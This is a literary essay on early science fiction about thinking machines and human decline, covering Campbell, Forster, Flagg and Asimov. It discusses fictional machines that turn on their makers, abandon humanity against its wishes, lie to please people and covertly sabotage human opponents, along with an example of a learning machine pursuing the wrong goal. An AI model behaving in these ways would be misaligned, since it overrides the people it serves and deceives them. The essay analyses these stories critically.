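Roal's speech begins with the physicist Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom. In a hydrogen atom, one electron orbits one proton. The electron can drop to an orbit nearer the proton, and it gives off a flash of light each time. Opposite charges attract, so the electron ought to fall all the way in, yet it always stops at the lowest orbit. Roal asks what wall holds it there. He then guesses that electric force curves space. If the two particles came close enough, they might bend space "beyond all bounds", and perhaps the wall would no longer keep them apart.

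He supposes that a proton and an electron would destroy each other if they met, a respectable but unpopular idea in 1932. According to *Reluctant Pioneer of Nuclear Astrophysics* (2021), the astronomer James Jeans first suggested it, and Arthur Eddington first applied it to the energy of the stars, in 1917. By 1920 Eddington was arguing that stars might shine by building hydrogen into heavier elements, which is much closer to the modern explanation. *Before Bethe* (2022) describes annihilation as purely speculative and says that most physicists and astronomers rejected it, although it kept a serious defender until the mid-1930s. Paul Dirac's proposal of antimatter gave the idea some new support, and for a while, according to *The Cosmos in Your Pocket* (2007), some physicists suspected that the proton was the electron's antiparticle. It is not, and the two do not annihilate each other. Physicists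 had also largely explained Roal's wall by 1932. Quantum mechanics implies that squeezing an electron closer to the proton takes more energy than the attraction releases.

Whatever its merits as physics, the guess serves the plot by giving F-1 an answer that it can't derive from what it knows but can confirm. F-1 replies that there is a step ahead "that no logic can justly ascend", but that the step is perfect when it works backwards. Many real problems are also easier to check than to solve. Finding a factor of a very large number can take a long search, while checking a proposed factor takes one division.

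This is a reasonable defence of human usefulness, but it depends on there being too many possible guesses for F-1 to try them all, which Campbell never says. A machine that can confirm a good guess could also produce guesses at random and discard the bad ones, and F-1 thinks much faster than Roal. The story also weakens the defence a little. Roal later says the secret had baffled him for a century and a half, his whole life, even though he had his imagination and the help of the older machines. Both partners may have been necessary, but F-1 was the new one, and the answer came within hours after it was activated.

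F-2 hardly needs people for its other discoveries. It works out the death beam by itself in minutes and finds a screen against it by the next morning. Trest's group had been assigned that problem, but no character mentions a result from them. F-2 finds the screen by logic, as the narrator promised machines always would, but most of humanity is dead by then.

### How humanity dies

The Outsiders' pale green beams burn out nerves and brains. Doctors in 2538 can normally revive the dead, but not the beams' victims. The beams also destroy trees, grass and microbes. The machines learn why when they study the bodies of dead Outsiders, which decay very quickly. The Outsiders have no resistance to Earth's bacteria, so they have to sterilize a planet before they can live on it. In H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898), bacteria kill Martian invaders who took no such precaution.

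The invaders leave the machines alone because they take them for tools. Roal imagines them concluding that Earth's life-form is sending out machines it controls, and that the invaders will soon have good machines to use. In the great battle they jam the radio, which could have stopped remote-controlled ships, but these ships think for themselves and need no instructions.

The machines nearly win that battle. Almost ten thousand of their small ships meet ten thousand giant ones, and F-1's generator is more efficient than anything the Outsiders have. The machines turn the captured death beam on its inventors and leave dozens of ships drifting with dead crews. The Outsiders then raise a black screen, which F-2 had believed impossible, and it stops both the heat rays and the death beams. The Earth fleet makes a last rush and disappears. Half an hour later, 9,633 enemy ships move on towards Earth,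 form a line from pole to pole, and sweep the planet clean.

F-2 reaches Roal and Trest in Denver a few minutes before the beams do. It admits its mistake and brings six machines that can throw a dark dome over them. The six can protect no more than two people, and even then F-2 has to build a seventh when the dome starts to buckle. An earlier discovery would probably not have saved many people, because at three machines a person, two million people would have needed about six million machines, and the night's work had produced fewer than ten thousand ships.

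By the time projectors on the ground drive the fleet off, the only living things on Earth are under the dome. Roal and Trest come out at the next sunrise to see the golden sphere. The story does not describe their deaths, but F-2 mentions in the last paragraph that they have gone into oblivion and that it will follow them.

### The first sphere

Under the dome, Roal predicts that the machine of the final evolution will be made of pure, living force instead of "iron and beryllium and crystal". He also argues that only life could have started this evolution. Simple chemicals might mix by accident and begin to live, but a machine that can copy itself, as F-2 can, is too complicated to arise by chance. This is close to Paley's argument about the watch, with life in place of God as the designer.

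F-2 tells the two men that it is going out to make what Roal has hinted at. So Roal supplies the idea for the last machine as well as the energy source for F-2. The machines no longer need a better weapon, because they have just beaten off the fleet and F-2 says the Outsiders have nothing that can hurt them.

This affects how much of the progress to credit to the invasion. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* says the attack prompted the first new machine, and that the later ones followed from it. A reader commenting on Variety SF's *John W Campbell, Jr's "The Last Evolution" (short story, singularity, free)* (2009) argues that beings of force were already implicit in the machines' gradual self-improvement and would have come anyway, only later. The machines could build F-1 in a day, so they had clearly been capable of something like it for some time, but the story gives no sign that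 they had planned to build it. The invasion seems to have prompted them to start, and they then continued without further prompting.

F-2 works through the day and into the night on a power plant, a metal cylinder nearly 500 feet high with a small brain inside to run it. When F-2 switches it on, the sky fills with cloud, and wind and lightning hit the site. After half an hour the storm stops, and a white globe about a foot across is floating above the plant.

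F-2 tries to probe the globe's mind, but the globe brushes F-2's thoughts aside. F-2 sends an order to the power plant and tries again. This time the globe answers, "You, of matter, are inefficient", and then, "I can exist quite alone." The globe fires a blue-white beam, but F-2 has already moved. A much larger red beam comes from the power plant and catches the globe as it leaps forward. The globe strains against the beam, shrinks, and vanishes.

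The order to the plant looks like a precaution. Campbell doesn't say what F-2 ordered, but the order comes after the globe first ignores F-2, and the plant is ready to fire when the attack comes. F-2 survives because it still controls a far bigger source of power than the globe does, not because anything in the globe's design restrains it.

The globe also reasons much as F-2 did the night before. F-2 destroyed its maker, F-1, because its own type was better, and the globe tries to destroy F-2 because beings of matter are inefficient. The cases differ in that F-1 was broken and had finished its work, while F-2 was intact and still useful. But F-2 and the globe both judge their makers by performance, and neither thinks it should spare a machine for having made it.

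F-2 designs with foresight, but it learns that something is wrong only after it has built the sphere and the sphere has shot at it. A slightly stronger sphere might have ended the story. The second sphere later tells F-2 that it "came near destroying all things".

F-2 then returns to the same plant and tries again. Campbell never explains what F-2 changes, or why the first sphere kills and the second doesn't. The only new circumstance he mentions is that C-R-U-1, the ruler, comes to float beside F-2 while it works. Perhaps the ruler improves the design, but Campbell gives no evidence of this. F-2 also takes a larger risk the second time, because if the golden sphere really can draw its energy from space itself, the power plant that destroyed the first sphere might not have been able to stop it.

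### Where the improvement stops

The golden sphere appears at sunrise in a violet haze and says, "I grow now." Within moments it doubles to about three feet across, and everyone present feels a rush of strength and well-being. It finds the Outsiders gathering for an attack on Mars, lets them fire all their weapons, and turns their flagship inside out and back again without damaging it. It then freezes all the energy in the ship, so nothing aboard can ever be warmed, cooled, opened or shut. Finally it tells them to go home, and they never return.

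F-2 knows of no better kind of being designed in the following 125,000 years, though the beings of force multiply to countless millions. It calls them "eternal, and omniscient". Metal machines gradually disappear until only F-2 is left, worn and oxidized. It calls its own type "poor and inefficient", in much the same terms as the first sphere used.

The line of successors stops partly because of how Campbell measures progress. People store memories in molecules, the older machines in atoms, F-2 in electrons, and the golden sphere in the fabric of space. Their energy sources follow a similar order, from food to blasted atoms to annihilated matter to space itself. Each design improves on the last by using something finer or more basic, and after space there is nothing left to use. If Campbell had measured progress by what a mind can understand or invent, the line would have had no obvious end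 short of omniscience.

The title suggests that Campbell meant evolution to end there, but F-2 is in a poor position to confirm this. It could not read the mind of even the first sphere, a failure only a few minutes old. The beings of force can also send F-2's record back through time, which no one in the story could do in 2538, so they may have learned much that F-2 could not follow.

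## Human decline under the care of machines

By the time the Outsiders reach Earth in "The Last Evolution", humanity has been dwindling for four centuries while machines do its work. In other stories, decline ends humanity, or comes close, without any invasion.

The argument behind them goes roughly as follows:

1. Machines meet every human need.
2. People stop using the abilities they no longer need, and those abilities fade.
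3. Children inherit the weaker abilities, so each generation starts lower than the last.
4. Eventually nobody can run the machines, replace them or live without them.
5. The population dwindles until no one is left.

Few of the stories spell out every step of the argument, which also combines losses that can occur separately. A population can shrink while the people who remain are as capable as ever, or it can hold steady while everyone loses the skill to understand the machines. People can also lose curiosity, the wish to find things out, or will, the readiness to act on what they want or know. Wells's Eloi seem to have lost skill, curiosity and will together, which makes decline look like a single process. Forster and Campbell give better reasons to treat these losses as separate.

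### The machine that nobody can mend

In *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909), people live underground, each alone in a small room where a worldwide system called the Machine supplies food, music and everything else at the press of a button. When Vashti, a lecturer, travels across the world to see her son Kuno, his room is exactly like hers, down to the temperature and the light, which gives her some reason to think the journey was pointless.

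These people are still intelligent. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* notes that the Machine leaves them free to concentrate on intellectual development while their bodies degenerate. They lecture to one another and exchange ideas all day, but they distrust anything learned at first hand. Their loss of skill is more dangerous. Each attendant knows only his own small task, and nobody alive understands the Machine as a whole.

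The people in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) are weak partly from disuse and partly because officials breed them to suit life in their rooms. Officials examine every infant and destroy any that promise to be too strong, on the grounds that an athlete could never be happy in such a life. They also refuse a man named Kuno permission to become a father, because they don't want his type to continue.

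Kuno's escape in Forster's story suggests that some of the general weakness is only lack of practice. He gets stronger by walking, then by working at a gap in the wall of a railway tunnel, and crawls home to bed when he has done enough for one day. When he finally reaches the surface, he lies in a hollow full of air that has escaped from the Machine. This air is mixed with the outer air, which hurts him whenever he tries to climb. The Machine's repair system, the mending apparatus, then drags him back underground.

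Years later, small faults appear in the music, the bathwater and the beds. People complain, are told that the mending apparatus will fix the faults, and get used to them. Then they learn that the mending apparatus itself needs mending, and neither they nor any other machine can repair it. The Machine stops, and the people underground die with it, including Vashti and Kuno. Forster leaves only the people on the surface to rebuild.

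Kuno had warned his mother that the Machine would let people die if it could work without them. Eliot's self-sufficient machines would fit that warning, but Forster's Machine can't work without competent people, and there are none left. His story therefore supports only the conclusion that losing a skill is fatal when the machines break down and there is no other way to live. Humanity survives because some people never depended on the Machine.

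### "Twilight", where nothing breaks

Campbell's *Twilight* (1934) has neither the breakdown nor the people outside. In December 1932, a real estate man named Jim Bendell picks up a hitchhiker, Ares Sen Kenlin, who says he belongs in the year 3059. An experiment threw Kenlin seven million years into the future, and he overshot his own time on the way back. Bendell tells the story to a friend, who narrates it.

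Kenlin first comes to a city that has been empty for at least 150,000 years, and perhaps 300,000. A taxi starts at once, and a restaurant serves him synthetic food. The telephone exchange has no calls to carry, but it works as soon as he presses a stud. Machines in the city order raw materials from machines elsewhere, and caretaker machines do the repairs. When a caretaker can't fix a machine, a service truck brings an identical replacement and takes the faulty one to a workshop, where other machines rebuild it. On Neptune, Kenlin finds a city whose machines no human has touched for more than three million years.

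Campbell's repair machines can be repaired too, which solves the problem that killed Forster's people. He doesn't explain how the system avoids accumulating small errors. Human speech has changed so much in the same period that nobody understands the old recordings. But the machines still make the same scented gardens and fill the air with the same rosy light, which people forgot how to make two million years ago.

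The remaining people are small and kindly, with large heads and enormous eyes. They can't read or write, and they know little about their machines beyond which lever produces which result. But their minds are still far better than ours. When Kenlin needs help with the mathematics of his journey home, one of them works out quintuple integrals in his head, though only because Kenlin asks him to.

Kenlin concludes that humanity is dying because it has lost "the instinct of curiosity". He sees this in the faces of a crowd that looks at him with friendly interest and then walks on. The evidence is thin, because these people had come out to see a rare ship landing. Their songs are also full of longing for something they can't remember. Kenlin admits that they wonder about the machines and the stars but adds that "they did nothing about it", which sounds more like a loss of will than of curiosity.

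Their ignorance also has a more mundane explanation. Anyone who went looking for knowledge would find recordings in an unknown language, with no writing to help decipher them. Kenlin says he learned more in six months than these people had in two or three thousand years, but he already knew the ancient language from which theirs descended, an advantage that a curious person born in that age would not have had.

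No other civilization or species is left to take humanity's place. As people advanced, they wiped out diseases, insects and dangerous animals, but each extinction upset the balance of nature and forced them to destroy something else. After they purified the water of microbes, the sea was lifeless within a generation, and only decorative plants and a few pets survived on land. Dogs grew clever enough to drive simple vehicles in races, but people stopped wanting them, and they died out too. Kenlin says that in earlier ages a new civilization always rose after the old one fell, but now a single civilization spans the whole solar system.

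People once had machines that could think, but somebody switched them off, perhaps millions of years ago, and no one knows how to restart them. Campbell never says who did it or why. Kenlin deciphers some records, starts five of the machines and connects them. He orders them to make "a curious machine", one with the quality humans have lost, and says they can spend a million years on it if they must.

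Kenlin's order to the machines is one for self-design, since they must build a new machine with the curiosity they lack. It also implies that thinking and curiosity are separate, as they are in the man who does integrals only on request. Kenlin could have asked the machines to cure human sterility or teach people the old language. Instead, he gives up on the people without asking them and tries to preserve curiosity in a machine.

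Several publishers turned "Twilight" down before *Astounding* took it. Isaac Asimov, then a fan of the magazine and not yet a writer, wrote to the editor to criticise the story. Hardly anything happens in it, so it would have disappointed a reader hoping for the battles of "The Last Evolution". But the critic Everett F. Bleiler later thought it was probably Campbell's best story, and in 1970 the Science Fiction Writers of America chose it as one of the best short stories from before their Nebula Awards began.

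### How fast the people disappear

| Story | Numbers | Skill | Curiosity | Will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Machine Stops" | Collapse when the Machine stops | Nobody understands the whole Machine | Weak, with a distrust of first-hand knowledge | Weak, except in Kuno |
| "The Last Evolution" | Nearly ten billion to two million before the invasion | Survives in a few scientists | Survives in a few scientists and explorers | Strong, mostly in games and adventure |
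| "Twilight" | Falling slowly | Lost, though minds remain powerful | Nearly gone, according to Kenlin | Nearly gone |

In Campbell's "The Last Evolution", the human population rises until 2100, when it is close to ten billion, and then falls steadily to two million by 2500. If the rate of decline is constant, this 5,000-fold drop means the population shrinks by about 2.1 percent a year and halves roughly every 33 years.

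This decline is fast, but it doesn't require an extraordinarily low birth rate. If parents are 30 years old on average when their children are born, each generation is a little over half the size of the one before, or about 1.1 children per woman. South Korea's rate was lower in 2023, at about 0.72. If the decline in the story had continued at the same pace, the last person would have died around 3180, so the Outsiders brought extinction forward by about 640 years.

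The figures in "Twilight" imply a much slower decline. Campbell's city of 100,000 people has one birth a month, or 12 a year. Some of its inhabitants live for 3,000 years. If everybody did, and their ages were evenly spread, the city would need about 33 births a year (100,000 ÷ 3,000) to replace the people who died. Only some people live that long, so it must need more. The birth figure may be unreliable, because Kenlin spends too little time in the city, three days, to have counted the births himself, and he presumably heard it from inhabitants who don't know what year it is.

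With 33 deaths and 12 births a year, the city loses 21 people annually, or about 0.02 percent of its population. At that rate the population would halve roughly every 3,200 years and fall to one person in about 54,000 years. In practice it would shrink faster, because a city with so few young people would soon have more than 33 deaths a year. Kenlin's machines may therefore finish their million-year task long after the last human has died.

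Births must also have fallen off late in the story's history, because extending the same rate of decline back 100,000 years would give the city about 180 trillion people. People had forgotten how to make their artificial light two million years earlier, so they lost their skills long before their numbers began to fall this quickly. In "The Last Evolution" the population falls first, shrinking by a factor of 5,000 while Roal and Trest are still doing excellent science.

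These two stories make it seem unlikely that declining ability causes population decline. People in "Twilight" lose their skills but do not die out for two million years, while humanity in "The Last Evolution" is nearly extinct even though people are still capable.

### Whether children inherit disuse

The step about inheritance is bad biology. A man who never lifts anything will have weak arms, but his children won't be born weaker because of it. The belief that they would is usually associated with the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, and Darwin accepted a version of it. The German biologist August Weismann attacked it in the 1880s, and most geneticists had given it up by the time Campbell was writing.

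An unused ability can still fade over many generations, for a different reason. If it no longer helps its owners survive or have children, mutations that damage it may spread, as they have in blind cave fish. The worry about weaker selection in Butler's *Erewhon* was closer to this idea. The process is usually slow, so seven million years might be long enough, but 400 years, or about 13 generations, would not be.

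In "The Last Evolution", Campbell says that a million years of training "does not slough quickly" from any form of life. With no real battles to fight, people turn to mock battles, athletics and adventure. Only what he calls "the poorer types of man" give themselves up entirely to idleness and emotion. This is a sensible objection to the idea that abilities fade when people stop needing them, since people with free time often choose to do difficult things. But if abilities don't fade, the fall in population needs another explanation, and Campbell doesn't offer one.

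The objection is weaker for skills that few people would practise for pleasure. Plenty of people would play games in a world without work, but it is harder to imagine enough of them maintaining a power station as a hobby. These skills can also disappear without any biological change. If one generation stops teaching its children to repair the machines, the children may be as intelligent as their parents and still be unable to fix them.

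This is the best version of the decline argument, and it resembles the worry that AI researchers now call gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as machines take over more of what people do. It fits Forster's attendants, each of whom knows a single task, and Campbell's people with their unintelligible recordings. It also makes the decline less final than the stories suggest, because people can relearn a lost skill if they have the time and the records. In only six months, Kenlin restarts machines that nobody has understood for perhaps millions of years and builds a way home.

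Birth rates can fall while people remain able to run their machines, as in South Korea. People may have fewer children because housing is expensive, they marry late or they would like to do other things. Eliot suggested a mechanism, since her imagined population shrank along with the demand for its labour, but in "Twilight" Campbell says only that the race was growing sterile.

Low birth rates are also a doubtful cause of extinction over very long periods. People who want children more than others do tend to have larger families. If they pass on that wish, by inheritance or upbringing, their descendants will make up a growing share of the population, and the decline should eventually slow or reverse. Thirteen generations may be too few for this to save the people in "The Last Evolution", but a race that has been comfortable for millions of years would have had plenty of time to recover, unless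 nearly everyone had become physically unable to have children.

### Breeding as the cure

If comfort weakens a race by changing what its children inherit, breeding might strengthen it again. Campbell pursued this idea in two sequels to "The Machine", the story in which a benevolent machine leaves people to look after themselves. "The Invaders" appeared in June under the name Don A. Stuart (Astounding Stories, 1935), and *Rebellion* completed the series in August (Campbell, 1935).

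"The Invaders" begins about 3,000 years after the machine's departure. Earth is a garden where people live easily and most have become rather stupid. Three-eyed aliens land, capture a group of people and dissect a young woman named Meg in front of her lover, Jan. They enslave humanity and begin breeding people selectively. They pair Jan, who is strong but dim, with Wan, one of the few intelligent women left, and use drugs to overcome any reluctance. When Jan is too old to work or breed, they kill him.

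Campbell nevertheless presents the aliens partly as benefactors. Their leader, who is fond of humans, reports that they were once a great race and compares his work to finding and reassembling the pieces of something. After his death, his successors become harsher. They produce strong humans for labour and clever ones for research, and they have a clever strain killed off when it starts to show independence.

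By the time of "Rebellion", the aliens have been on Earth for 3,000 years, and humans are so reliably honest and obedient that they hold senior posts. One of them, Bar-73-R32, manages the eugenics department and wants to breed people capable of more original thought, at first only to advance the economy and technology. He discovers from the records that the aliens destroyed the last such strain, so he invents lying and continues in secret. Within a few generations, his project produces people with photographic memories and psychic powers. They devise a force field that the aliens' weapons can't penetrate, and the aliens surrender and go into exile on Venus.

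Eugenics was an active political cause when these stories appeared. According to English Heritage's *Eugenics in Britain*, Francis Galton coined the word in 1883 for the study of influences that improve "the inborn qualities of a race", an idea now widely discredited. *Defective data*, an article on Britain between the wars, describes the Eugenics Society's campaign to legalise the voluntary sterilisation of people it classed as "mentally deficient", among others. Parliament rejected the society's bill in July 1931. *Evangelizing Eugenics* (Kohlman, 2018) examines how the British and American movements tried to win over newcomers. One of its main sources is To-day and To-morrow, a popular series of short books.

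Eugenics had more success in America. The Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation in 1927, and North Carolina, where Campbell wrote "Twilight", set up a state Eugenics Board in 1933. His readers would therefore have recognised the idea of a eugenics department without much explanation, though this does not prove that he supported such laws.

In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the British scientist J. D. Bernal called normal man "an evolutionary dead end", but he expected people to improve themselves by replacing parts of their bodies with artificial ones rather than by breeding. According to *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, he also considered that people might give up science and art for a simpler and more satisfying life. Campbell would probably have called that degeneration, but Bernal allowed that it might be a reasonable choice.

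"The Invaders" and "Rebellion" rest openly on the assumption that initiative is inborn, and that a race can lose it through comfort and regain it through breeding. This assumption is easier to overlook in the other decline stories. Success in both stories depends on what the race can do, so the deaths of Meg and Jan count for little beside the recovery of human intelligence. Campbell lets humans defeat the aliens, who are tyrants by the end, but his plot still vindicates their breeding programme, because it produced the humans who win.

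Selective breeding can change inherited traits, so it is sounder biology than the idea that the effects of disuse are inherited. The harder problem is who chooses the traits, since the aliens and the officials in "The Machine Stops" both improve the race by their own standards. The aliens breed for obedience because obedient humans are useful to them, and the officials destroy strong babies because weak people fit their society better. Bar-73-R32 has better aims, though he also begins with the economy.

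"Twilight" also gives a reason to doubt the cure. Kenlin is an experiment in human genetics. His father made him "the first of the new race", and the rest of the world followed. The people with no curiosity, seven million years later, are presumably descended from that improved humanity. In "Rebellion", Bar-73-R32 breeds a new strain and also has it taught to value independence, so readers can't tell whether the breeding or the teaching made the difference.

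## Why the machines stay friendly, or do not

In Campbell's "The Machine", published in February 1935, a machine abandons Earth for what it believes is humanity's own good. In "The Invaders", set 3,000 years later, aliens conquer Earth easily because the machine is gone. Whether it was right to leave depends partly on what people want from a friendly machine.

Suppose a man who has drunk four whiskies asks his household machine for a fifth. An obedient machine pours it because he asked. A machine devoted to service supplies whatever he wants, so it may have poured the drink before he asked. A guardian machine locks the cabinet, because it protects people from harm whether they like it or not. A benevolent machine does what it thinks is good for him, which could mean pouring the drink, refusing it or telephoning his brother.

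An obedient machine's kindness depends on the person giving it orders. A guardian or benevolent machine can refuse a bad order, but people then have to live with its judgment of what is good for them.

### Campbell's case for trusting machines

The machines in "The Last Evolution" are "designed to help and cooperate". Campbell never spells out the argument behind this phrase, but it seems to have three premises. First, a machine built to serve people will go on serving them. Second, greed belongs to living things, whose ancestors had to struggle for food and territory, and machines have no such ancestors. Third, a machine that designs a better machine will give it the same purpose. If all three are true, people have little to fear even from machines far cleverer than they are.

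*Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* calls "The Last Evolution" more optimistic than Wright's "Automata", because people and machines live together peacefully until a third party attacks. The machines show their goodwill most clearly when they have almost nothing left to gain from people. In the passage reprinted in HiLobrow's *The Last Evolution (8)*, Roal, a man, says that nature has removed "the parasite that would hold back the machines", meaning humanity, and that this is for the better. One of the machines replies that they fought with all their powers to save his race and failed.

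Butler's machine masters treated people kindly because they needed people to feed and repair them, but self-interest explains this case less well. Roal's hints are still useful to F-2, but the machines also protect Trest, who contributes nothing that anyone mentions.

### Machines that learn

Francis Flagg's "The Mentanicals" (*Amazing Stories*, April 1934) contradicts the first premise. Flagg was the pen name of Henry George Weiss. In the story, a man travels to a future where intelligent machines called the Mentanicals rule and the remaining humans live wretchedly. The Mentanicals descend from learning machines that people had built to work for them.

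A machine that learns does not stay as its builder made it, which is a problem for the premise. A machine might learn to stoke a house's boiler from an owner who corrects it whenever the pressure rises or falls too far. It may learn to keep the family warm, or only to keep the pressure gauge at a certain mark. The owner can't tell which by watching it while the family is at home, because it behaves the same way in both cases. If it keeps burning coal after the family moves out, it probably learned only to maintain the pressure.

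Flagg's story is a counterexample to the claim that machines built to serve must go on serving, but it gives no general reason to expect that learning machines will stop. Many people learn all their lives without turning on their families, and Campbell's science-machines have also learned a great deal and remain loyal.

### Whether greed needs a history of struggle

The second premise is more plausible. Animals that failed to take food or defend territory often left no descendants, so it isn't surprising that animals today are sometimes greedy. A machine that people design and build has no such history, and people would have no reason to make a tool such as a lathe greedy.

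In Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the robots revolt because a scientist made some of them more like living things by giving them pain and irritation. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous machines, omits this cause and describes the robots as ones that "grow in power and intelligence" and destroy humanity.

But the struggle to survive also helps to explain kindness. Animals that fed their young and stood by their companions tended to leave more descendants, and human sympathy probably began this way. A machine without evolutionary ancestors would not inherit that sympathy either. This is a reason to expect machines to be indifferent, and someone would still have to build in goodwill.

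Indifferent machines can still be dangerous. A machine will come into conflict with another machine or a household that needs the same coal, even if neither is greedy. Campbell's own first sphere has no ancestors that fought for food, yet it attacks its maker, F-2, within minutes because it considers beings of matter inefficient. The sphere also counts against the third premise, since F-2 was trying to save people when it built a machine that would not spare even its maker.

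Machines may also come to have a history of struggle. If they breed and compete for fuel, as Marshall imagined, then after enough generations they might be as greedy as any living thing. The second premise holds only as long as a designer, human or mechanical, decides which machines get built.

### "The Machine"

"The Machine" opens in the early twenty-second century. For about 150 years, the Machine has fed everyone, kept the weather warm and run the government and the economy. It has also wiped out disease and vermin. Most people spend their time lounging naked or playing games. A few have taken up old skills as hobbies, such as growing food in soil or reading old books. One of them, Tal Mason, has just finished building a 1940s propeller plane and refining the fuel for it. The Machine forbids anyone to fly the plane because it is dangerous, and already provides perfectly safe automatic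 air cars.

Then the air cars, food dispensers and televisors stop working all over the world. The Machine announces that it is leaving and explains where it came from. More than 22,000 years earlier, on a planet of Sirius, a people rather like humans built machines that could think. They put several to work on scientific problems, and one obvious problem was how to make a better thinking machine. The machine with that job advanced slowly at first, but "as it improved itself, it advanced more and more rapidly". It eventually became the Machine that came to Earth.

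This is the clearest account of recursive self-improvement in these stories. In "The Last Evolution", each new design helps produce the next, but the work slows down after F-2. Here Campbell says directly that the process speeds up because the machine doing the designing is also the machine being improved. The process also starts without an invasion, when the builders set the machine to work on its own design because it was an interesting problem.

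Its builders told the Machine to make life better for them. It took over their government, their economy and all their work, and after many generations they had become ignorant and superstitious and worshipped it as a god. The Machine concluded that it was not making life better for them if it considered the race and not only individuals. It left so that they would have to learn to look after themselves. In the 1950s it reached Earth, where it again did everything for people. Now it sees them declining in the same way, and it is leaving to find another people to help.

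Before it leaves, the Machine tries to encourage people by telling them that many individuals will die but the race will survive, and that the hobbyists already know how to grow food. That night people are cold for the first time in their lives. Many turn to violence and cannibalism. Mason and a small group of self-taught people escape to a northern city that has stood empty since the twentieth century. There they repair old machinery, grow crops and fight off raiders who come to seize women.

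Campbell's ending casts doubt on whether the Machine was right to be so harsh. Over the next few generations, the raiders mostly die out, and the descendants of Mason's settlers drift south, where the climate is mild and they can pick food off the trees. They no longer work or think very hard, and they eventually worship the memory of the Machine, which they call "Gaht", presumably a worn-down form of "God".

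The Alignment Forum's *History of AI Risk Thought* lists Campbell's "The Machine" with Čapek's *R.U.R.* among the fiction that took up Butler's idea of machines replacing humans as the dominant agents on Earth. This idea fits Čapek's robots better than the Machine, which gives up its dominance after 150 years. The danger in Campbell's story comes from people's dependence on the Machine, and they suffer most when it is gone.

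### Whether leaving was kind

The publisher's blurb on ReadersVibe's *The Best of John W. Campbell* calls the Machine "ultimately benevolent" and its departure a gift that nobody wanted. This may have surprised readers more in 1935 than it would now. In his 1976 introduction to the collection, Lester del Rey recalled that every science fiction reader of that earlier era wished that machines would one day make everything easy.

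The case for the Machine leaving is that people grow more dependent on it the longer it stays. Mason and the other hobbyists can still grow food and mend engines, but after a few more generations there might have been no one who could. If the Machine was certain to stop one day, an early stop would probably kill fewer people than a late one. But it has run for more than 22,000 years and nothing suggests that it is about to fail, so the only threat to its service is its own decision to leave.

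Even if the Machine was right to end its service, it did so in a terrible way. A doctor who takes a patient off a strong drug usually lowers the dose over weeks. The Machine could have announced its departure ten years ahead, run schools in farming and medicine, and kept the heating on until the first harvest. It could at least have let Mason fly his plane. Instead, it discouraged the skills it now expects to save the race. It should have warned people even though they might have ignored the warning and prayed to it, as the people of its first planet did.

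The Machine had already seen on its first planet what happens to people who have everything done for them, but it did everything for people on Earth anyway. Perhaps the order to make life better left it no choice, or perhaps it had become much better at engineering without becoming any better at understanding what people need. The second explanation is consistent with Campbell's phrase about faster and faster progress, which refers to the design of thinking machines.

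Leaving was plainly bad for the individuals who froze, starved or were eaten, so the Machine has to argue that it was good for the race. But a race benefits only if some of its members do, and it is hard to count even the people born afterwards. Had the Machine stayed, different couples would have met and had different children. The later people exist only because it left, so it is odd to say that leaving made them better off. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in the 1980s. The Machine can still argue that a world of capable people is better than a world of idle ones, even if it is better for nobody in particular. Many people believe something similar, but most of them would not call it kindness.

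The Machine's departure also fails when judged by its effect on humanity as a whole. Mason's descendants are soon idle and worshipping again, with fruit trees in place of the food dispensers. The departure looks even worse in Campbell's two sequels, where people recover their abilities only after alien conquerors breed them for intelligence. The Machine probably meant well, but it was wrong about what would help, and people who had no say in its decision suffered for the mistake.

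### Benevolence by rule

Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround", in the March 1942 issue of *Astounding*, was the first to state in full his Three Laws of Robotics, a set of rules for the machines' good behaviour. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. It must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the First or Second Law. Asimov credited the Laws to Campbell, by then his editor, but Campbell said he had only picked them out of what Asimov was already writing.

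The Laws require robots to guard humans and to obey them, and they put guarding first. A robot that follows them won't carry out an order to kill, which solves the worst problem with obedience. The manufacturer builds the Laws into every robot's brain, so a robot's good behaviour doesn't depend on its remembering its original purpose or lacking greed.

In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury need selenium to repair the equipment that shields their base from the heat, and they will soon die without it. They send a robot called Speedy to a pool of selenium some miles away. Hours later they find it running in circles round the pool and singing Gilbert and Sullivan. The order was given casually, so its pull was weak. Speedy is also an expensive model, so its makers had strengthened the Third Law to protect it. Something near the pool is dangerous to robots, and at a certain distance the danger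 pushes Speedy away exactly as hard as the order pulls it in, so it circles there. One of the engineers finally risks his life by walking out into the heat, and Speedy comes to rescue him because the First Law overrides everything else.

Asimov's robots weigh the Laws against each other, and each Law has more or less force depending on the case. If the Laws formed a strict ranking, even a casual order would outweigh any danger to the robot, and Speedy could not have got stuck. Weighing the Laws makes the robots less predictable, but it also allows for common sense, since a robot can let a tiny risk count for very little.

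The harder problem is deciding what counts as harm. In "Liar!" (May 1941), a mind-reading robot called Herbie knows that the truth would hurt people's feelings. It counts this as an injury, so it tells everyone what they want to hear, and assures the psychologist Susan Calvin that the man she loves returns her love. Herbie's lies obey the rule against harm as it understands it, but they do more damage than the truth would have. When Calvin finds out that the man is engaged to someone else, she asks Herbie a question that will hurt somebody whether it answers or stays silent, and its mind breaks down.

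The First Law would have stopped Campbell's Machine from leaving Earth, because it protects "a human being" and forbids letting people freeze through inaction. Asimov later loosened the law. In "The Evitable Conflict", which appeared in June 1950, just outside the period, calculating Machines run the world economy and have come to apply the First Law to humanity as a whole. They quietly ruin the careers of a few people who oppose them, because they think humanity would suffer if those people succeeded. Engineers produced these Machines in ten steps, each time using one positronic brain, Asimov's fictional robot brain, to help design a more complicated one, and nobody can now check the result in detail. The law has survived ten rounds of redesign, but it now protects the species instead of the individual, the same change that led Campbell's Machine to leave.

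### "With Folded Hands ..."

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands ...", published in *Astounding* in July 1947, the machines never leave. Underhill sells household robots in a small town until a rival firm offers sleek black humanoids better than anything in his shop. They follow a single Prime Directive, "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They charge almost nothing at first, then ask people to sign over their property, which most people gladly do. Underhill is soon bankrupt, and the humanoids are running his house.

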